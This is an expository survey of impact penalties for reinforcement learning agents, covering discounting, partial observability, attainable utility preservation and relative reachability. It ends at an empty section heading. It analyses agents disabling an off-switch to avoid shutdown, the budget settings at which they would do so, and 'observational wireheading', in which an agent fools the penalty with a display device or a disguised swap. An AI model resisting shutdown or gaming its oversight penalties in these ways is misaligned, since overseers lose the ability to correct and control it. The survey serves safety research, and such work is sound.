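# Impact measures for reinforcement learning agents under partial observability, and how they relate to discounting

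## Decision problems with hidden information, value and discounting

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program, called the agent, a numerical reward for its actions, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An impact measure is a second number for how much the agent has changed its surroundings compared with some default behaviour, usually doing nothing. Designers subtract it from the reward so that the agent finishes its task with less disruption.

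Impact measures are needed because the reward a designer writes down leaves out some of what the designer cares about. One can treat what is left out as missing information, by assuming that a true objective exists and the agent does not know it. The mathematics of acting on incomplete information is therefore relevant to side effects. Discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones, is also relevant, though less obviously.

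### Side effects and the case for a general penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains side effects with the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room where a vase of water stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on where the box is, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and earns nothing extra.

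The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also have to think in advance of everything else the robot could damage, such as the room's electrical sockets and walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for such problems, describes writing out all these constraints as "labor-intensive and brittle". In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write, because someone who builds a box-carrying robot has thought about boxes. An impact penalty is a stand-in for the environment part, which has to cover whatever could go wrong beyond the task and is where most omissions happen.

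Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons why a penalty on change in general might stand in for the missing part of the reward. First, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one remedy might serve many designers. Second, they argued that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. The second argument holds only on average, because some changes are harmless or welcome, and a penalty based only on the size of a change penalises those too. Lindner and colleagues therefore call penalising large changes a coarse approximation to the missing part of the reward.

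### Markov decision processes and value

The standard model of an agent's choices over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function assigns a number to each step. In the examples here, that number depends only on the current state, so it is written R(s). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in.

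A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each would bring, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the greatest expected sum that any policy can achieve from state s. The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected sum for an agent that takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Each defines the other:

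V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a)

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)

Take the robot and reduce the room to two states, the near side and the far side. The robot earns 1 for every step it spends on the far side with its box, and 0 on the near side. From the near side it can cross, which takes one step, or wait. Once across, it stays. With γ = 0.9:

V*(far) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

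Q*(near, cross) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q*(near, wait) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Crossing at once is the better action, so V*(near) = 9. Delaying by one step lowers the value by 0.9, to 8.1. If the vase is on the direct path and going around it takes two steps instead of one, the detour also has a value of 8.1, so an optimal robot with this reward breaks the vase to gain 0.9.

All of these values are for one reward function and one discount rate. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) makes both explicit by writing V*_R(s, γ), which helps when there are several objectives. Suppose another reward function gives 1 for each step on which the vase is intact, and only the robot can break it. Under that function, a room with an intact vase has value 10 and a room with a broken one has value 0. The box-carrying reward does not count this loss.

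### Two readings of the discount rate

The discount factor γ can express a preference for earlier rewards. A reward now is then worth more than the same reward later, much as money is when it could be earning interest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with γ near 0 as short-sighted and one with γ near 1 as giving future rewards more weight.

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the process continues another step. Suppose that after every step the run stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent has done, and that every reward before the stop counts in full. The agent collects the reward r_t at step t only if the run has not stopped after any of the t earlier steps, which has probability γ^t. Its expected total reward is therefore the discounted sum Σ γ^t r_t.

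The expected length of a run follows from the same reasoning. Step t takes place with probability γ^t, and the expected number of steps is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 this gives ten steps, including the first, which always happens. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) leaves out the first step and uses γ/(1 − γ), which gives 19 periods for a discount factor of 0.95 and would give nine for 0.9. The ten steps are an average, and run lengths vary widely. Slightly more than half of all runs last seven steps or fewer, while about one in eight lasts longer than twenty.

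Reading γ as the probability that a process continues at each step gives a way to choose it from facts about the system. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting twenty years. Twenty years is 175,200 steps, so γ^175,200 = 0.7 and γ is about 0.999998. On this reading, a robot with γ = 0.9 and one decision an hour would have an expected working life of ten hours.

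Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that an agent with a fixed deadline should change its policy as the deadline approaches. An agent that faces the same chance of stopping at every step always has the same expected time left, so it has no reason to change, and some policy that does not depend on the time step is optimal. The same argument applies if the event is the arrival of new instructions rather than the end of the run.

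The equivalence requires a constant chance of stopping. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a single γ may misrepresent termination that depends on states or actions. For example, if a robot's owner switches it off after an accident, its expected lifetime depends on how it drives.

The discount factor γ affects behaviour however one interprets it. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three possible first actions. At γ = 0.9 their discounted returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. At γ = 0.2 the first is best, and an agent that maximised its long-run average reward would take the third.

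### The general form of an impact penalty

Lindner and colleagues write most of the proposed penalties in one form:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The baseline b_t is the state a default policy would have reached by time t. The deviation d measures how far the actual state s_t is from that baseline, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent also needs a prediction model, because it must estimate an action's effects before acting.

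Amodei and colleagues observed that if the penalty compared the present state with the initial one, the agent would resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. The penalty therefore uses what would have happened under a passive policy as its baseline, so that the agent is not penalized for those changes. Later proposals differ mainly in which baseline they use and in whether d compares the states themselves or what the agent could still achieve from them.

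The robot example illustrates the effect of the weight λ. Let the baseline be the robot standing at its starting point beside an intact vase. Let d increase by one if the vase is broken and by one more if the robot is away from its starting point. On the direct route, the robot earns 1 − 2λ per step from the first step, totalling 9 − 18λ. On the detour, it loses λ for the step on the way and then earns 1 − λ per step, totalling 8.1 − 9λ. Staying put earns 0.

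| Penalty weight λ at γ = 0.9 | What the optimal robot does |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | crosses directly and breaks the vase |
| between 0.1 and 0.9 | goes round the vase |
| above 0.9 | never leaves its starting point |

For a general γ, only weights between 1 − γ and γ produce the detour in this example. At γ = 0.6 the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and at γ = 0.5 or less no weight works. The penalty for a broken vase recurs at every later step, and a short-sighted agent discounts those steps heavily, while the loss from a slower route comes early. The exact limits depend on the made-up room, but a weight that works at one discount rate can fail at another.

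### Partial observability and the belief state

The penalty above assumes that the agent knows the current state. A robot whose camera cannot see behind the sofa may not know whether it has broken anything. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent receives the observation instead of the state.

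One observation is often too little to act on, so the agent has to use its memory. Kaelbling and colleagues summarise everything it has done and observed in a belief state b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After action a and observation o the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

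Their example is a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. An agent that would hit the end of the corridor stays where it is. The agent's initial belief assigns probability 1/3 to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. It would probably have reached the goal from cell 2, so it probably did not start there. The belief becomes 0.1 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4, because an agent that started in cell 1 could now be in cell 2. After the agent moves east again without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in cell 4 rises to 0.736.

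Given the current belief, the rest of the history adds no information about the state. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new MDP, whose reward is the average of R over the belief. An optimal policy for this belief MDP is optimal for the original problem. However, beliefs form a continuous space even when the world has only four cells, and solving such problems exactly is very difficult in general. Actions in a POMDP can also be useful for the information they provide. The robot may take a longer route because it gives a view behind the sofa.

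### Hidden state and hidden objective

"Partially observable" covers two situations that are easy to confuse: a robot may be unable to tell whether there is a vase behind the sofa, or it may see the vase but not know whether the owner cares about it.

Both fit the definition of a POMDP, since the unknown objective can be part of the state. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues did this with the hidden-goal MDP in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). Each of its states pairs a world state, which the assistant sees, with the user's goal, which is hidden from the assistant and stays fixed for the whole episode. Later work on assistance games has a similar structure, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function but only the human knows the parameter that determines it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains that once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's best response is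 the solution of a single-agent POMDP.

Hidden states and hidden objectives still differ greatly in practice. A robot that assigns a 30% chance to a vase being behind the sofa can drive over and look. But if it assigns a 30% chance to the owner caring about the vase, inspecting the vase won't help, because the evidence has to come from a person. The two kinds of uncertainty also cause different problems for an impact penalty. When the state is hidden, the agent can't be sure how far it has departed from the baseline, whereas an agent with a hidden objective can know exactly what has changed without knowing what the change is worth.

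The problem is still hard when only the objective is hidden. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether a hidden-goal problem has a policy of a given value is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. No efficient algorithm is known for problems in this class. Their proof relies on a user whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the episode ends, a kind of case they call pathological. The difficulty therefore depends largely on how and when the objective is revealed.

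Most work on unknown goals assumes that the agent can fully observe the world. *NOPA* (2023), a study of household assistants, describes this assumption as common. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, say the same of earlier analyses of assistance games before they drop it. Turner and colleagues keep the assumption. They suggest defining a negative side effect as a loss of potential value under the unknown true reward function. The agent in their POMDP observes every state of the world, and only that function is hidden from it.

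## The 2018 proposal to measure impact over histories of observations

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility U = u − μR, where u is its task, R its impact and μ the penalty weight. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through a noisy wire, with a tiny chance that it doesn't arrive. One version of R uses a large set of utility functions, meant to include roughly everything people care about, and takes the largest change in any function's expected value that results from switching on the AI. They doubt that a designer could safely find μ by starting high and lowering it, because the AI might stay idle through a million reductions and then go straight from idle to dangerous at the next one.

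In 2018 Turner, later the first author of the 2022 paper on side effect regularization, also compared outcomes across many utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein had estimated how much value each function would end up with, while Turner estimated how much the agent could get if it tried to maximise that function. He called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP penalises the agent for both losing and gaining abilities. For example, an agent that spends all the steel on paperclips loses the ability to build bridges, and one that takes over a steelworks gains the ability to do many things.

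### Attainable utility over histories

At each step, Turner's agent takes an action and then receives an observation, without direct access to the state of the world. Its history h is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. One action, ∅, is the null action, which means doing nothing. The agent also has a model p that gives the probability of the next observation from the history and the chosen action. Partial observability is therefore part of the definition. One could compute a belief state from h, but Turner doesn't need one because his utility functions apply to actions and observations, and p predicts observations directly.

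A utility function u assigns a number from 0 to 1 to a sequence of actions and observations. Turner's set 𝒰 contains every such function that a program can compute and that assigns 0 to an empty sequence. The agent's observations are empty after someone deactivates it.

The attainable utility of u after action a₀ is the best expected score over that action and the next m steps:

Q_u(h, a₀) = Σ_o₀ max_a₁ Σ_o₁ … max_a_m Σ_o_m u(a₀ o₀ … a_m o_m) · p(o₀ … o_m | h, a₀ … a_m)

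This calculation is called an expectimax because it alternates between averaging over what the agent might observe and choosing the best action in response. Suppose one of two doors is unlocked, either is equally likely, and a lamp shows which one it is. The agent can try one door, and u is 1 if it gets through and 0 otherwise. An agent that waits and looks at the lamp can attain 1. If it covers the lamp first, it has to guess and can attain only 0.5. Covering the lamp counts as impact, even though the doors are unchanged, because the agent has lost information it could have used.

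The function u scores only the steps from a₀ onwards, while the model p uses the entire history. Turner wanted to measure what the agent can still do, separately from what it has already done. A commenter objected that this misrepresents some goals. If the goal is to do exactly five jumping jacks in the history of the universe, and the agent has already done five, under the formula it must still do five more to succeed. Turner replied that readers should think of each function as the goal of a newcomer, who gets no credit for someone else's jumping jacks. The commenter mostly accepted this.

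### The penalty for one action

To find the impact of an action within a plan, Turner compares two continuations from the same history. In one the agent takes the action and then does nothing for the rest of the plan. In the other it does nothing from the start. The penalty is the weighted average size of the difference:

Penalty(a) = Σ_u 2^(−ℓ(u)) · |E[Q_u after inaction] − E[Q_u after the action]|

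ℓ(u) is the length of a program for u, so simple functions get more weight. The expectations E are over the observations the model predicts while the agent waits. The absolute value penalizes gains as much as losses.

Suppose an agent plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. For opening the door, Turner compares "open, wait, wait" with "wait, wait, wait". For walking, he compares "open, walk, wait" with "open, wait, wait". At each step, the baseline includes whatever the agent has already done, whereas in Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline the AI was never switched on.

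The long-term penalty is measured after waiting until the end of the plan, so it captures effects that take time to develop but misses those that fade before then, such as a temporary improvement to the agent's own abilities. Turner therefore also computes an immediate penalty from what is attainable right after the action, and uses the larger of the two.

The agent plans over a finite epoch, for which Turner suggests 100 years, and the horizon m for attainable utility is at least as long. Later versions of AUP use a discount rate instead. A finite horizon can give full weight to everything inside the window and none to anything after it, so the agent has a reason to consider when it acts. One flaw Turner listed is that the penalty covers less of the long term as the epoch runs out, so an agent might postpone its most disruptive actions. This happened on a small scale in his tests. In a gridworld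 where a dog walks across the agent's route, the agent waited until near the end of its plan to enter the dog's path. The long-term penalty assumes that the agent stands still after each step, and standing still in the path would do harm, so the agent entered it only when little waiting time remained.

### Setting the weight with a reference action

A penalty of 0.03 means little by itself. Its size depends on the set of functions and on the horizon, and adding functions that no action affects would dilute it. Turner's remedy was to measure a small reference action on the same scale. He imagined a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip on request. The immediate penalty for triggering it is the ImpactUnit, and a budget N fixes how many units the agent may use:

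u′(plan) = u_A(plan) − Σ Penalty(action) / (N · ImpactUnit)

Here u_A is the agent's own task, and the penalty weight λ from the general form is 1/(N · ImpactUnit). If making a paperclip has a penalty of 0.01 and N is 5, then λ is 20. Since u_A is never above 1, a plan whose penalties add up to more than 0.05, or five paperclips' worth, scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing.

The agent recalculates the unit at every step, so Turner had to protect the unit from manipulation and accident. Any action that the agent expects to raise the unit incurs a scaled penalty of 1.01, which is more than achieving any goal can offset. In case the reference action happens to be disruptive, he suggested taking the smallest non-zero value among fifty similar actions, and then the smallest the agent has ever calculated. If the unit is zero, every action except ∅ incurs a penalty of 1.01 and the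 agent stops. A commenter expected these precautions to be too restrictive because roughly half of all actions might raise the unit slightly and so be off limits, which Turner called "a great point".

The penalty described so far applies only to future plans, so an unlucky agent could accumulate more penalty than the expected benefit justifies. Suppose pressing a button has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.5. If the button keeps failing, the expected benefit of each new press still exceeds its penalty. Turner added a term that subtracts the penalties already incurred during the epoch, unless the agent does nothing from then on. With this term, the agent stops pressing after at most five attempts.

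The budget makes the weight easier to interpret but does not determine it. Turner proposed starting with a small N and raising it until the agent becomes useful. This resembles a procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein considered unsafe, and Turner conceded that nobody knows which new plans N + 1 allows before trying it. The advantage of his version is that the step size is known. Later work sets the weight by search instead.

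### The paint bucket

In Turner's simplest example, an agent can do nothing, knock over a bucket and paint the floor, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its task is to paint the floor. Turner replaces the set of all computable functions with four, each with weight 1/4: the floor is painted, the floor is not painted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is not in the closet. The horizon is three steps, the unit is 0.5 and N is 1, so the agent doubles each penalty before subtracting it.

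| First action | Attainable functions that change | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Task utility minus scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint | "not painted" falls from 1 to 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Enter closet | "painted" and "not in closet" fall from 1 to 0 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |

The agent paints the floor and then does nothing. Painting does not change the attainable utility of "painted", because the agent could have painted on a later step anyway. The penalty arises because the agent can no longer achieve the opposite goal. The penalty for entering the closet is twice as large because the agent can't get out and can no longer reach the bucket.

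Painting is worthwhile only if the product of budget and unit exceeds 1/4. If a smaller reference action gave a unit of 0.1, with N still at 1, the scaled penalty for painting would be 2.5 and the agent would leave the bucket alone, even though the paint and the floor were the same.

### What Turner proved

In the first theorem, "no free attainable utility", Turner proved that if an action changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes the attainable utility of some other function in 𝒰. A commenter found the proof unclear, but there is a short one. The function that is always half of u_A is computable and different from u_A. Its attainable utility is always half that of u_A, so the two change together.

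The proof shows only that the penalty is above zero. It sets no lower limit on the penalty's size, and the function that changes may have a very small weight. The theorem also needs the full set 𝒰. Another commenter described a room in which all the vases and flowerpots are already broken, and a set of functions that depend only on intact vases and flowerpots. Even if that set is infinite, no action in the room ever has a penalty. Turner agreed, but suspected that many finite sets would work in practice, because resources and freedom of action help with almost any goal.

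A second result rules out offsetting after the fact. Under some impact measures, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might then smash it to return the world to its baseline. Under AUP, the total penalty is a sum of absolute values, so a further action can never reduce it. The proof doesn't cover offsetting in advance. If the agent expects people to react strongly to its plan, it can avoid a later penalty by first taking steps to prevent the reaction.

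The bound on single actions follows from the range of u_A. The task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing is worth at least 0, so the agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1. This bound applies to the impact that the agent's model predicts, so the actual impact can exceed it if the model is poor.

Turner's theorem on shutdown applies the same comparison to an agent that would otherwise disable its off-switch. Suppose it expects to gain U in utility by staying on. It stops resisting if

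U < Penalty(disable) / (N · ImpactUnit)

and since U is at most 1, it always stops resisting when the right-hand side is above 1. In his example the agent stands in a row of three squares, with one auxiliary function for being in each square, and a human will switch it off with probability 0.95. After shutdown all three functions are at 0. If the agent disables the switch, it can attain 1 on each of them in the 95% of cases where shutdown would have come, so the penalty is 0.95. With a unit of 0.5 and N = 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

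In this example, the budget N determines whether the agent disables the switch. Suppose shutdown has probability q and the task is to reach the far square, which is worth 1 and can't be reached after shutdown. Disabling the switch then raises expected utility by q and incurs a penalty of 2q/N. Regardless of q, the agent accepts shutdown at N = 1 and disables the switch at N = 3. Turner expected the penalty for disabling a switch to be far above the threshold for any cautious N, but he did not prove this.

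The agent's observations also affect the shutdown calculation. Suppose it first puts the chance of shutdown at 0.1%, and the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.002. When it then sees the human reach for the switch, the baseline, which is conditional on the history, includes a nearly certain shutdown, and the penalty rises to almost 2. The agent has no incentive to make its earlier, mistaken expectation come true. However, the penalty is the same whatever the source of the shutdown. A commenter pointed out that the switch might be a supervisor's signal, which would be dangerous to ignore, or merely an obstacle in the environment, which the agent should remove. Penalising every gain in ability prevents the agent from either ignoring the signal or removing the obstacle.

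The last theorem concerns dynamic consistency, which means the agent later evaluates a plan as it expected to when it made the plan. Turner proved it for a constant, non-zero unit, but gave only an informal argument for a unit that changes from step to step. He also needed a fixed epoch, because an agent that always looked the same number of steps ahead seemed inconsistent to him.

Even with a constant unit, the proof misses a case. The rule against overspending drops past penalties when the agent does nothing from then on, which can reverse a preference. Suppose one action brings the task utility to 0.5 and a second brings it to 1, with scaled penalties of 0.4 and 0.3. At the start, taking both actions is worth 0.3 and taking only the first is worth 0.1, so the agent plans to take both. After the first action, the agent abandons this plan, because stopping is now worth 0.5, with the past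 penalty dropped, while continuing is still worth 0.3. Subtracting past penalties in both cases would restore consistency, but they would then cancel out of the comparison, and the agent with the faulty button would again press it forever.

### The constant penalty of 1.01

The commenter with the vases and flowerpots read the first theorem as evidence that AUP biases the agent towards inaction, not that it measures impact. To make the point, he proposed a much simpler measure, a penalty of 1.01 for any action other than ∅. This constant penalty has every property on Turner's published list of what an impact measure should have, except being a "natural kind", meaning a measure based on a simple, universal idea.

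The theorems support this objection because they limit how much an agent may do without guaranteeing that it can do anything useful. With a scaled penalty of 1.01 for everything, later actions cannot reduce the total, and the agent never takes an action above the limit or resists shutdown. It is also consistent over time because it never does anything.

Turner answered that being a natural kind was one of the required properties, and that he was considering adding usefulness to the list. He read the first theorem differently, as proof that no clever complete plan can advance the agent's goal and leave everything else unchanged. He also expected human approval to make the penalty less blunt. Shutdown affects almost every attainable utility, so an action that makes people more likely to switch the agent off has a higher penalty than one they approve of. The commenter replied that AUP would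 then depend on human values, although Turner had wanted a measure that did not. The commenter doubted that any measure could be independent of values, rule out catastrophes and still leave the agent useful. For example, an agent under such a measure could not stop an asteroid, even if it knew that everyone wanted it to. Turner thought it too early to conclude this from a formulation that one person had worked on for two months.

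Armstrong and Levinstein had also encountered the asteroid problem, and proposed splitting the job between two AIs. One computes the x-coordinate for aiming a laser and the other computes the y-coordinate. Each AI's objective covers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts as having low impact, even though they deflect the asteroid when both are on. This method requires people to know in advance which large effect they want.

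Turner could answer the charge that AUP is useless by pointing to the paint bucket and to several small gridworlds in which AUP agents completed tasks. These examples show that the penalty is not equivalent to a constant 1.01. They are weaker evidence about partial observability, because the agents planned with access to the simulator and the auxiliary functions were indicators of board states.

### Effects that do not reach the observations

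An impact measure over observations can still penalize the agent for changes that are out of sight. If the agent breaks a vase behind the sofa, it can no longer drive over and see an intact one, and the penalty includes that loss. The difficulty arises when an action also changes what the agent would see.

Another commenter gave the example of an agent playing Go online against a friend. With its first action, the agent irreversibly replaces the friend with a simple program but keeps the friend's name on the screen. It can no longer beat the friend at Go, but a utility function that checks the screen for the friend's name and a winning position is at least as attainable as before. Turner replied that such a function never verified who the opponent was, and that a stricter one would detect the swap. The commenter answered that the name had been a reliable check until the agent's own action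 made it unreliable. The full history contains that action, but the utility function u scores only what comes later. Turner traced the failure to a step missing from the attainable-utility calculation and said he would fix it.

Turner's list of ways to defeat the penalty includes a deliberate version, "observational wireheading". The agent builds a device that detects which utility function it is currently maximising and displays observations that keep the attainable score unchanged. The agent can then pursue its real task without limit. As a defence, Turner proposed checking each action against the task and adding a penalty of 1.01 for any action that does not make the task more attainable than doing nothing would. Building the device should fail this check because it does not advance the task. The check assumes that actions are fine-grained. If "go to the store and buy food" counts as one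 action, the agent can hide a useless step inside a useful one. For that case, Turner suggested a stricter rule, under which the agent follows the plan that is best for its task alone and stops when the impact becomes too high.

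## Penalties on lost or changed value in fully observed environments, 2018 to 2020

No computer can calculate Turner's 2018 penalty exactly, because it covers every computable utility function and every possible sequence of observations. Researchers developed penalties that a program could compute by assuming that the agent sees the whole state of the world, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. In a small MDP, an agent can learn optimal values by trial and error and store them in a table. They also replaced the infinite set of utility functions with a finite list of goals, and the fixed horizon with a discount rate.

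Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, based their penalty on a set of goals, with one goal for every possible state of the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, let the designer choose the goals and kept the name attainable utility preservation (AUP). Neither group tested an agent with limited observations, though Turner and colleagues speculated that a small set of goals related to the task would also produce cautious behaviour under partial observability.

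### Relative reachability

Earlier work on safe exploration often required that the agent could still get back to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues objected that this test gives the same answer whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Their alternative starts from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is the measure's own discount rate, separate from the task's. If the agent never reaches y, γ_r^N counts as 0. At γ_r = 0.9, a state two steps away has reachability 0.81. At γ_r = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Reachability is an optimal value for a reward function that gives 1 on the first arrival at y and 0 otherwise.

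Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states y, when one compares the actual state s with a baseline state b:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(reach(b; y) − reach(s; y), 0)

Suppose a room holds two vases, so there are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the intact room. After it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so at γ_r = 1 the deviation is 2/4. After it breaks both, the deviation is 3/4. The simpler unreachability measure, 1 − reach(s; b), is 1 in both cases.

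Newly reachable states do not offset lost ones. If only the first vase is broken in the current state and only the second is broken in the baseline, the agent can reach two states from each. One of the baseline's two can't be reached from the current state, so the deviation is 1/4. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Empowerment could stay the same if the agent swapped one object for another, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not penalize destroying the first object.

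The measure becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. With many vases, each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so k broken vases give a deviation of 1 − 1/2^k. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the deviation, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but did not try it.

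### Attainable utility over states

Turner and colleagues described reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers correct the mistakes they notice, and the agent optimises the new version. A correction is no use if the agent has already broken the equipment that the corrected task needs. The agent should therefore stay able to optimise the correct reward function. Since nobody has written that function down yet, Turner and colleagues proposed preserving the agent's ability to optimise other reward functions, in the hope that this would also preserve its ability to optimise the correct one.

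The designer supplies a finite auxiliary set of reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For an action a in state s, with ∅ again standing for doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q*_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale replaces the paperclip device of 2018 as the unit of impact, though the designer can still use the penalty of some mild action. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the current state, the immediate reward is the same for a and ∅ and cancels, leaving γ times the difference between the optimal values of the states that a and ∅ lead to.

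Krakovna and colleagues give a common form for both measures:

d(s; b) = Σ_x w_x f(V_x(b) − V_x(s))

For relative reachability, x runs over states, V_x is the reachability of x, and f keeps only losses. For AUP, x runs over auxiliary reward functions, V_x is the optimal value under x, and f is the absolute value. A designer can combine either choice of x and V_x with either f. If AUP uses one reward function per state, each giving 1 for a single visit to that state, its values V_x are the same as those in relative reachability.

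The choice of list affects how much must be computed. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is feasible only in small gridworlds, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs one table of values per auxiliary function.

### Three baselines

The state b can come from the beginning of the episode, from a simulation in which the agent never acted, or from a simulation in which it skipped only its latest action.

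The starting-state baseline can cause interference. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent's goal is elsewhere, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the agent is penalized for a change it did not cause. It avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

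An inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person also eats the sushi in the simulation where the agent does nothing. But it can cause offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues' Vase environment tests with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the simulation, so after the agent rescues it and collects the reward, the agent incurs a penalty at every further step until it puts the vase back on the belt.

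The stepwise inaction baseline, like the one in Turner's 2018 proposal, includes the agent's earlier actions, so the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase. From then on the intact vase is part of the baseline, and putting it back would be a new deviation. This baseline depends only on the previous state, whereas the inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start.

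The stepwise baseline alone misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt and it breaks two steps later. When the agent acts, the vase is intact. By the time it breaks, the agent's latest action makes no difference to it, so the broken vase is in the baseline as well. Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at one later time step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every step, with weights that fall with delay:

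RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k V_x(state after k idle steps from s)

Let x be a state with an intact vase, and let reachability be undiscounted. If the vase stays off the belt, RV_x is 1. If the agent puts it on the belt, V_x is 1 now and one step later, while the vase can still be rescued, and 0 afterwards. RV_x is then 1 − γ², so the loss is γ², or 0.81 at γ = 0.9. If the vase instead breaks after twenty steps, the loss is γ^20, or about 0.12. An agent with a low γ therefore receives only a small penalty for damage that takes a long time to appear.

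Adding rollouts does not separate harmful offsetting from useful offsetting. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind may knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Closing the door would be desirable here because it undoes the agent's own effect. They argue that offsetting is harmful when it reverses the purpose of the task and useful when it reverses only a means to that purpose, and that neither baseline distinguishes the two cases. Rollouts can also give the wrong penalty for an action that needs a follow-up. If an agent jumps, for example, the simulation gives it no way to prepare for landing.

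Doing nothing is also not always a harmless default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the inaction baseline.

### Losses only, or any change

Relative reachability originally penalised only losses. This seems reasonable because gains make the agent better able to do what people want, but Turner and colleagues answered that people must also remain able to correct the agent. In Turner's 2018 shutdown example, disabling the off-switch raises the auxiliary values, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

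Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising absolute change can impede an agent that is supposed to make a desirable change, since many useful actions open up new possibilities. It also penalises reversible steps more often than penalising only losses does. In the Vase environment, every penalty on absolute change penalised taking the vase off the belt, so under the inaction baseline the agent had a penalty to offset.

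### The discount rate inside the measure

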